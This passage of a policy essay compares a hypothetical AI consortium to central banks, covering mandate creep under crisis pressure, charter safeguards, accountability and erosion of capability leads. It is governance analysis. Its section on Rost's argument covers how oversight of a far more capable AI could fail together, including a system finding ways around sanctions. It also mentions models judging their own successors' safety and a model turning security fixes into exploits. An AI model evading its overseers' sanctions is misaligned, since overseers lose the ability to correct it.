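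Some of this has already happened. Governments and central banks asked Anthropic for help, and Anthropic had to decide whom to help first. The US government then took over some of those decisions. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July the partner lists for Project Glasswing and for Daybreak, a similar OpenAI program, needed government approval. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Quartz (2026) describes the new program, Gold Eagle, as a central government body with authority over which partners get new models.

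The rest is inference. It is reasonable to guess that the lawyers would stretch the charter, because both the Fed and the ECB read their own powers broadly when a crisis was bad enough. The demand about secret flaws is the weakest inference, because it rests on the ECB's example alone. The Fed asked for no policy changes from the countries that received its swap lines.

### The case for greater pressure

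Central banks can stop a financial panic because a panic is a shortage of money, which they can create. This unique tool does little for a failing power grid or an epidemic. A highly capable AI system might help with either, or with an attack on hospital software or a shortage of a vital material, so a consortium that owned one would receive more kinds of requests.

Suppose six kinds of emergency each have a 10% chance of happening in any year, independently of one another. A body that can help with only one kind has a 10% chance of facing a request in a given year. For a body that can help with all six, the chance is:

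1 − 0.9⁶ ≈ 47%

Over ten years, an AI consortium should expect six requests instead of one. Each request it granted would make the next harder to refuse, because the government making it could point to the precedent.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, makes a similar argument about an AI system that itself holds some governing authority. A common test for moving a task to a higher level of government is whether the lower levels have shown that they cannot do it. Rost argues that if the system does nearly everything better than human institutions, it passes this test for "an indefinitely expanding range of problems". Rost also expects the system's routine success to gradually displace the institutions below it. Governments that relied on a consortium for repairs might similarly stop training people to do them.

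The tool would also improve while the charter stayed the same. The Fed's power to create dollars has changed little in decades, yet Warsh complained in a 2025 lecture, posted online by the Hoover Institution, that the Fed had acted like a "general-purpose agency of government". A consortium's tool would actually be general-purpose. With each new model, the consortium could do more things that its founders had not considered, without asking anyone for new powers.

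This argument is strong when a consortium has banned its rivals, but a tool can be relevant to a crisis without being what a government most needs. A government facing an epidemic may be short of nurses and vaccine factories, which a better model would not supply. If other organizations have comparable systems, the government can also ask them instead.

### The case for weaker pressure

A charter can permit a consortium to refuse emergency work, or it could go further than Intelsat's agreement and forbid such work unless ministers voted for it. Officials who refused would then be following the charter, and governments that expected a refusal would have more reason to prepare. This would work best where governments had another way to cope, as the British government did when the Bank of England held back in 2007. If the consortium were the only source of help, its members would probably vote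 to waive the rule.

Members may also hold their own systems. If six of the nine countries in the scenario had been able to make their own repairs, the consortium could have helped the other three at once without ranking any of them. Having their own systems would remove most of the pressure, but MAGIC and Forethought's project would rule this out by banning rival systems. Stricter enforcement of such a ban makes members more dependent on the consortium in an emergency.

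States also guard security more closely than bank lending, which is probably the best reason to expect less pressure. In 2008 Congress was content to let the Fed choose which foreign central banks received dollars, but in 2026 the US executive expanded its own role in AI very quickly. The June order created a voluntary review of new models. WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on the day of the signing, told the law firm's clients that they would have to decide whether to take part and on what terms. Ten days later, on June 12, the government issued a directive that Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called "unprecedented". By mid-July the government was reportedly approving the companies' partners. If a consortium had its computers in the United States, the US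 government might be more likely to take over the consortium's work than the consortium would be to take over the work of governments.

That would put an elected government in charge, but only one country's. A European bank that lost access to Mythos 5 in June had no more say in Washington than at Anthropic. A government that takes over hastily can also do damage. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* quotes a warning that a blunt restriction "can hurt defenders, slow patching".

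A consortium whose members had banned the alternatives would probably feel at least as much pressure to make repairs as the central banks felt to lend. But it would probably find it harder than the central banks did to set terms for governments. Ireland accepted outside demands about its budget, but few states would let an outside body decide what their intelligence agencies must disclose.

### Other writers on finance and AI

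Many writers have applied the lessons of financial crises to AI, mostly to argue for rules on AI companies. Gruver (2026), in *FDR's lesson for AI regulation*, compares today's AI industry to the largely unregulated finance of the 1930s. Orynbayev (2026), in *We need a Department of AI*, draws on experience helping to steer Kazakhstan out of the 2008 crisis. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, would give industry-run bodies a narrow role under public oversight. INSEAD Knowledge also considers self-regulation necessary but insufficient, because each firm can manage its own risks well and still miss a danger to the whole system. These writers compare AI companies to banks but do not consider what happens to the institution that rescues the banks.

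*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) makes the most detailed comparison with banks, using Basel III, the international banking rules that followed the 2008 crisis. Mehta would score each model that a company uses internally by multiplying its training compute by its autonomy (how independently it acts) and its reach (how much it can affect), each rated from 0 to 1. A model with 100 units of compute, an autonomy of 0.8 and a reach of 0.5 would score 40. If the company isolated the model and cut its reach to 0.05, the score would fall to 4. Models with higher scores would face tighter controls, much as banks with riskier loans must hold more capital. The system would start as a voluntary pilot and later become law, so its coordinator's powers would grow, but only with legislators' approval.

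Wagman (2026), in *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, argues that finance is a better model for AI than nuclear arms control, because private companies build advanced AI and operate across borders. Wagman recommends something like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards against financial crime. Governments created it in 1989 to fight money laundering and expanded its task in 2001 to include terrorist financing. But its members agreed to the expansion, which makes it a more reassuring precedent than the ECB's letters.

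One proposal would instead expand a central bank's role. Denton (2025), in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a post on the blog Bank Underground, suggests that payment systems could serve as "chokepoints" for monitoring and controlling AI agents that spend money. This may be practical, since an agent that cannot pay for anything can do less harm. It would also follow a familiar pattern, in which a central bank takes on a new task because it happens to have a suitable tool.

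Two works come closer to the argument about mandates. One, *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026), argues that people give up control to AI gradually, "one delegation at a time", in organizations where nobody is in a position to refuse. It points to stock exchanges, which halt trading when prices move past a preset level so that nobody has to decide in a panic. The paper is about who can stop an AI system, whereas the central bank cases are about who can stop an institution from helping too much.

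Rost comes closest, describing three ways in which an AI system's authority could outgrow its limits. Legislatures could give it more tasks because it did the first ones well. It could exceed its powers in a crisis and win approval afterwards because the intervention worked. Or the boundaries of its task could be too vague to constrain it. Rost does not apply this to a consortium run by people, and treats central banks mainly as an example of accountability that works.

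Yet each of Rost's three routes has a close match among the central bank cases. Congress gave the Fed new lending tasks in 2020 after the Fed's 2008 programs had worked without losses. The Court of Justice approved the ECB's promise to buy bonds after the promise had calmed markets, and the line between monetary and economic policy was vague enough for the ECB's stated objective to settle the case. No one in this literature seems to have developed the full argument that a consortium with a unique tool would outgrow its charter as the central banks did. That argument is an inference from Rost's reasoning about AI systems and the evidence about central banks.

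*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that AI policy has fallen into an "analogy trap" by treating AI as a familiar kind of thing, such as a product, a platform or a piece of infrastructure. That criticism would extend to comparisons with central banking. It applies well to Basel-style scores, which depend on being able to measure a model's risk somewhat like a loan's. It applies less to the argument about mandates, which requires only that officials and ministers respond to a crisis much as they did in 2008, not that AI resemble money.

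## Where the comparison fails and which safeguards carry over

Officials running an AI consortium might respond to a crisis much as central bankers did in 2008, but the consortium would differ from a central bank in at least four ways. Some would make its mandate more likely to expand, and others less likely. The differences also affect which limits on central banks are worth copying.

### The source of the monopoly

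Only a central bank can create reserves, because the law gives nobody else the right. A legislature could give the treasury the same right, and the treasury could use it almost at once. A consortium's monopoly might rest partly on a legal ban on rivals, but it would also need a great deal of computing power, the consent of the countries that host its computers, and a technical lead, which a legislature cannot transfer by passing a law.

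A state that lost access to a consortium's computers could not build anything comparable during a crisis. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, estimates that Huawei's AI data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

The model itself, however, is a file that members could copy. A country has good reason to keep only one central bank, because if two institutions could create dollars independently, neither could control inflation. Twelve states, by contrast, could run the same repair model without getting in each other's way, although every copy would give thieves another target. Sharing the model would therefore ease the pressure. If the consortium kept the only copy and rivals were banned, its monopoly would be harder to end than a central bank's.

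### Buying time and fixing the problem

Tucker writes that central banks "can buy time but cannot enhance long-run prosperity". The Fed's loan kept AIG open but did not make the debts AIG had insured any safer. A lasting fix always required work by someone else, which gave central bankers a good argument for handing the job back.

Unlike a central bank, an AI system might do the whole job. If a consortium's model ran a country's power grid better than the country's own engineers could, the government would have to accept worse service to take the task back. Few ministers would choose that, so this difference makes the consortium's role more likely to expand wherever it provides a continuing service.

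A single software repair differs from a central bank's intervention because it is finished once the software works. The Fed still holds trillions of dollars in bonds, partly because banks came to rely on the reserves it created to buy them. If the consortium's model repairs a country's payment software, the country needs nothing more from the consortium, as long as its own engineers can maintain what the model wrote.

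### Judging whether the body is doing its job

Anyone can check inflation against a target each year, but AI safety has no comparable figure, and the absence of a disaster is weak evidence that a consortium is well run. Suppose a badly run consortium has a 5% chance of causing a disaster in any year and a well-run one has a 0.5% chance. The badly run one would still have about a 60% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, compared with about 95% for the well-run one.

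Outside reviews can help, but they do not replace a published figure. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, unusually deep access to its private data. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers move faster. Much of it also had several plausible interpretations.

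METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold, and even with this much access, it could not say for certain whether they had.

This difference matters less for rescues, because nobody could tell from inflation figures whether the AIG loan was necessary either, but it would greatly affect what a consortium's officials want to do. Tucker favors narrow powers partly so that central bankers have to earn prestige through results. A consortium's main task would be safety, and the public couldn't see the results of that work as they could see bank cards working again after an outage. Officials who wanted recognition would therefore find emergency repairs much more rewarding than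 the safety work their charter assigns them.

### Several states and no common electorate

In June 2011 the British MP George Mudie complained to Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England, that MPs could only "ask simple questions" and listen to "very erudite explanations". King and his colleague Paul Tucker replied that setting interest rates was the Bank's job, but that Parliament could change or abolish the arrangement.

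The ECB cannot give that answer so easily, because changing its treaty takes the agreement of every member state. Tucker thinks Mario Draghi's burden was that he did not serve "a fully fledged democratic state" that could save itself without the ECB's help. Still, EU citizens elect a parliament that questions the ECB, and an EU court can review its decisions. A consortium's founders would have to create both. Until they did, voters in one member country could replace their own minister but would have no common election in which to change the consortium's policy. Irish voters faced a similar limit in 2011, when they changed their government but the ECB kept its position on bondholders.

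The lack of a common electorate makes expansion harder to correct. Members of a consortium might at least find it easier to leave than members of the euro, because they would lose only their access to the system and would not need a new currency. A country's threat to leave would be credible if it had other systems to turn to, but not if it had agreed to a ban on them.

### Rost's argument about oversight

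Rost asks whether the usual controls on unelected bodies would work on an AI system far more capable than its overseers. Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, the paper divides accountability into three parts: openness about what the body does, answerability to someone who can demand reasons, and sanctions for poor performance. Central banks publish minutes, their leaders testify before legislatures, and politicians choose who leads them. Legislators can still judge central bankers, with help from economists on their staff. Each check also works without the others, so a secretive central banker must still testify and may lose the job.

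The separation matters a great deal. Suppose each check has a 20% chance of failing in a given case. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is:

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

Now suppose that all three checks depend on the overseers' ability to evaluate what the body does, and that this ability has a 20% chance of failing. The chance that all three fail together is then 20%, which is 25 times as high as if they failed independently. The percentages are invented, but Rost expects this kind of joint failure with a system that its overseers cannot evaluate. People who could not follow the system's published reasoning could not tell a good justification from a bad one, so they would not know when to impose a sanction. The system might also find a way around any sanction they imposed.

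One objection is that the argument is circular. The standards come from democratic theory, which assumes that people can understand those who govern them, so a system defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail them. Rost replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions, which a rigged test would not. This only partly answers the objection, since a test can be fair to central banks and still be impossible for the kind of system the paper describes to pass.

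The argument is more useful for a consortium if it does not assume that everything the system does is incomprehensible. Suppose people run the consortium and the AI only advises them. The director can publish decisions, appear before ministers and lose the job, so openness and sanctions partly survive. Answerability depends on the task:

- **Repairing software:** Engineers can test the repair before they install it, so ministers do not have to take the model's word for it.
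- **Ranking countries:** The director can explain the choice if people made it. If the director followed a recommendation that nobody at the consortium understood, ministers will learn little by asking why.
- **Judging the consortium's own models:** If the system advises that a more capable model is safe to leave unwatched, there may be no independent way to check. Here Rost's worry applies almost fully, even though a person signs the decision.

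An adviser can also become the real decision-maker. Rost discusses *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could consult a commercial program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, but could not let it determine the sentence. Later research found that the program did no better than untrained volunteers with very little information. A judge risks little by overruling an adviser like that. An official who overruled a far better adviser in a crisis, and turned out to be wrong, would probably lose their job. Human control of a consortium would therefore be weakest when its advice was most valuable, even if officials kept the formal power to overrule it.

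Mudie's complaint shows that legislators can feel outmatched by human experts too. The gap between legislators and an AI system would be wider, but for any task whose results people can test, the difference is one of degree.

### How quickly a lead erodes

A consortium's lead might not last. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarizes research by Epoch AI on five tests covering mathematics, science and games. The cost of reaching a given score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The decline is fastest just after a model first reaches that score, at about 75-fold a year, and slows to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Companies may be able to charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up.

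In the invented payment crisis, repairing one country's software used $6 million of computing. If costs fell at the average rate, the same work would cost about $460,000 a year later and $36,000 after two years. The cost of real repairs would not follow test scores so closely, because engineers would still have to check and install them. A low price also helps only those the owner allows to buy.

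Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a better guide to when a monopoly ends. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, found that on December 3, 2026, the best of them, the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score that a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model was 177 days behind. The gap is wider in the skills that matter most for software emergencies. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compares the open-weight model GLM-5.3 with the leading closed models of the time.

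A lag of several months is long compared with a crisis. If banks need a repair within three weeks and only the newest model can do it, an open-weight model that catches up six months later is no help. But if the fault returned the following year, the same repair would no longer require the consortium. The Fed keeps its power to create dollars, so pressure on a consortium over any particular kind of emergency should fade faster than pressure on the Fed.

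The spread of capable models also creates emergencies. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an overview of the group's research, describes a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did so for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Defenders can use such models too, but a country with slow engineers might ask the consortium for help more often.

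Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, cautions against overrating open models because the leading companies are also getting cheaper at any given level of performance. A more serious problem for the comparison is that all these figures come from a competitive market, whereas MAGIC's ban on rivals would also cover the open-weight models that are catching up. The monopoly of a laboratory like CERN or one of Bostrom's companies should therefore erode much more than MAGIC's. But falling costs would make MAGIC's ban harder to police, because an illegal copy of an older system would need less and less computing to do the same work.

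### Models that laboratories do not release

Public comparisons probably understate the laboratories' lead over open-weight models. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If a laboratory used its model privately for 60 days before releasing it, an open-weight model that matched it 93 days after release would be 153 days behind.

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites sources who describe the two companies' unreleased models as far more powerful than their public ones. People inside and outside the companies are debating whether to keep future models internal altogether. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, used a chart published by METR to estimate that Anthropic's internal models were on average about five points ahead of its public ones on a capability index between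 late February and late September 2026.

Having a model early can be very useful. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding product Codex, on the company's Astra model. Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release and said it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months.

Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects this gap to widen. Releasing a model takes safeguards, legal work and product design, which slow down research, while the rewards for being first to reach superintelligence keep growing. Patel would bar a laboratory from using a model to build its successor until the public had used that model for at least 90 days. This builds on a proposal by Anthropic's Dario Amodei for a waiting period that did not include public release.

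A consortium could adapt Patel's rule by giving each new model to its member governments for 90 days before using it to develop the next one. Members would never be more than one model behind the consortium's best, so they would depend on it less in an emergency. The rule would slow research and make theft easier. But if the consortium kept its best system to itself, it would keep its unique tool for as long as it stayed ahead, and outsiders could not measure its lead.

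### What the safeguards achieved for central banks

Six kinds of safeguard might limit a consortium. The table gives a strong and a weak result for each from the central bank cases.

| Safeguard | Strong result | Weak result |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow wording | The 2010 ban on rescuing single firms held in 2020 and 2023 | It did not cover the Fed's far larger bond purchases |
| Outside approval | The Treasury closed Fed programs in 2020 | Paulson supported the rescues of 2008 and would not have vetoed them |
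| Expiry dates | The Bank of England stopped buying gilts on schedule in 2022 | The Fed revived some swap lines three months after they expired in 2010 |
| Losses for elected bodies | Congress voted $454 billion to cover losses in 2020 | The Treasury's backing for TALF in 2008 avoided a new vote |
| Court review | A German court made the ECB explain its purchases in 2020 | US courts never settled whether the government could take its stake in AIG |
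| Governments' own crisis powers | A 1991 law let US regulators protect depositors within a weekend in 2023 | The euro area's rescue fund was too small for Italy and Spain in 2012 |

Rost considers a limited scope easier to design than most other controls on a powerful AI system and suggests a remedy for each way the scope might grow. A rigid constitution would stop legislatures from adding tasks one at a time. Procedures agreed in advance would cover emergencies, and an independent body would rule on vague boundaries. These remedies resemble several of the safeguards in the table, so the central bank record is a fair test of them.

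### Charter wording and outside approval

Narrowly worded limits carry over to an AI consortium if they forbid specific actions. The 2010 ban on Federal Reserve programs set up to rescue one company worked because anyone can tell whether a program breaks it. Limits based on purpose are much easier to stretch, as the Court of Justice showed when it let the ECB's stated objective decide what counted as monetary policy. For the same reason, a duty to "develop AI safely" would be easier to stretch than a ban on working on members' live systems without a vote of ministers.

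The growth of the Fed's bond purchases shows that a ban on one route can leave another open. A consortium's founders could not list every route, but they could forbid everything the charter does not mention until ministers approve it. This would delay some useful work, but it is the only way to word the charter narrowly without having to predict what the system will be able to do.

Outside approval needs a carefully chosen voting rule. In the invented payment crisis, nine of the twelve members wanted help. A two-thirds majority requires eight votes, which the recipients could supply themselves. If approval required ten votes, at least one member with nothing to gain would have to agree. The three members outside the crisis could then block the repairs by voting together, and they might demand something in return for their approval.

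Approval must also be fast and binding. Rost describes an EU procedure that lets national parliaments object to a proposed law within eight weeks. If the objections reach one-third of the votes, the European Commission must reconsider, but it can still go ahead. Twelve parliaments used the procedure in 2012 against a proposal on strikes and other collective action, and the Commission withdrew it, though it cited a lack of support among governments. Eight weeks would be too slow for a three-week crisis. Ministers could vote within a day, and they would not need to understand the model to decide whom it should help.

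### Expiry dates and losses

Expiry dates may carry over best, because twelve governments that disagree would find it hard to stop a program with no end date. If the program expires by default, as some of the Fed's did in 2020, its supporters have to win a vote to continue it.

Rost gives the older example of the Roman Republic, which could appoint a dictator in an emergency for no more than six months. Cincinnatus is said to have resigned after sixteen days. The paper also warns that the rules for ending emergency powers are usually weaker than those for granting them. For AI, the danger is that a country still depends on the consortium when its mandate expires. An expiry date would also need a requirement that the consortium train the country's engineers to maintain its work before it leaves.

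Making elected bodies bear losses is a safeguard that carries over badly. In finance, a possible loss can force a legislature to vote on a large sum. A consortium could charge each country $6 million for its repair, but a government losing $300 million a day would readily pay. The serious loss would come from something like pausing the monitoring of a dangerous model, and no government could set aside enough money to make up for a disaster. Charging for repairs would not restrain anyone, but it is still worthwhile because it creates a public record of who received help.

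### Court review

Judges were good at making the ECB give reasons but poor at deciding whether those reasons were right. A court could also make a consortium give reasons, provided that the treaty named a court, said who could sue and allowed quick temporary orders. Temporary orders would matter because a final ruling can take years. The Court of Justice ruled on the ECB's bond promise almost three years after the ECB made it. With a similar delay in a case about the consortium, a country would have been using repaired software for years before the court ruled.

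Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle to judicial review than it was in the ECB cases. According to Rost, the court in *Loomis* could not make the company reveal how its program worked, because the company treated this as a trade secret. METR's experience with Anthropic's redactions suggests that a consortium would also have strong reasons to withhold evidence. Its treaty would have to give judges access to secret material and to experts from outside the consortium. The judges could then decide whether the charter allowed a repair and whether ministers had approved it, though probably not whether the system was safe.

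### Tucker's two constitutions

Tucker proposes a "Money-Credit Constitution" for central banks and a "Fiscal Constitution" for governments. The money-credit part is about which powers an independent central bank should have. In an earlier lecture, *The only game in town*, he asks whether such a bank should act directly on long-term interest rates and the cost of private credit, and concedes that some measures central banks took after 2008 "arguably stretched the boundaries of their mandates".

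But Tucker admits that better limits on central banks would not cure the main problem, because politicians could still wait for the central bank to act. He suspects that one cost of central bank independence has been too little effort on governments' own institutions. The fiscal part would therefore settle three things in advance:

1. What the government will do in a deep recession when interest rates are already close to their lower limit.
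2. How it will track who gains and loses from the central bank's actions.
3. Whether it will put capital into failing financial firms as a last resort, or credibly refuse all bailouts.

One option is to make taxes fall and benefits rise more in a severe recession without a new vote. Tucker notes that to prepare for this, governments might have to carry less debt in normal times.

This idea carries over better than any limit on the consortium alone, because it addresses the lack of an elected fallback. Members could decide beforehand what their governments would do if their engineers could not cope, publish who benefited from each intervention, and either guarantee emergency help or rule it out. They could also reserve part of the consortium's computers for emergencies, under ministers' control, and train national engineers to run the model. In the payment crisis, a reserve of two-fifths would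 repair two countries' systems at a time and all nine by the fifteenth day, while the engineers working alone would need three weeks. A reserve of one-fifth would take 27 days, so it would be almost pointless.

The consortium could use the reserved computers for research in ordinary times, so the main burden would be interruptions and training. The harder problem is that governments seldom prepare for a crisis that voters are not thinking about. Tucker says central bankers can only talk about this, and a consortium's director would have no more power over the members than central bankers have over governments. But the founders would be negotiating a treaty anyway and could make these preparations a condition of joining.
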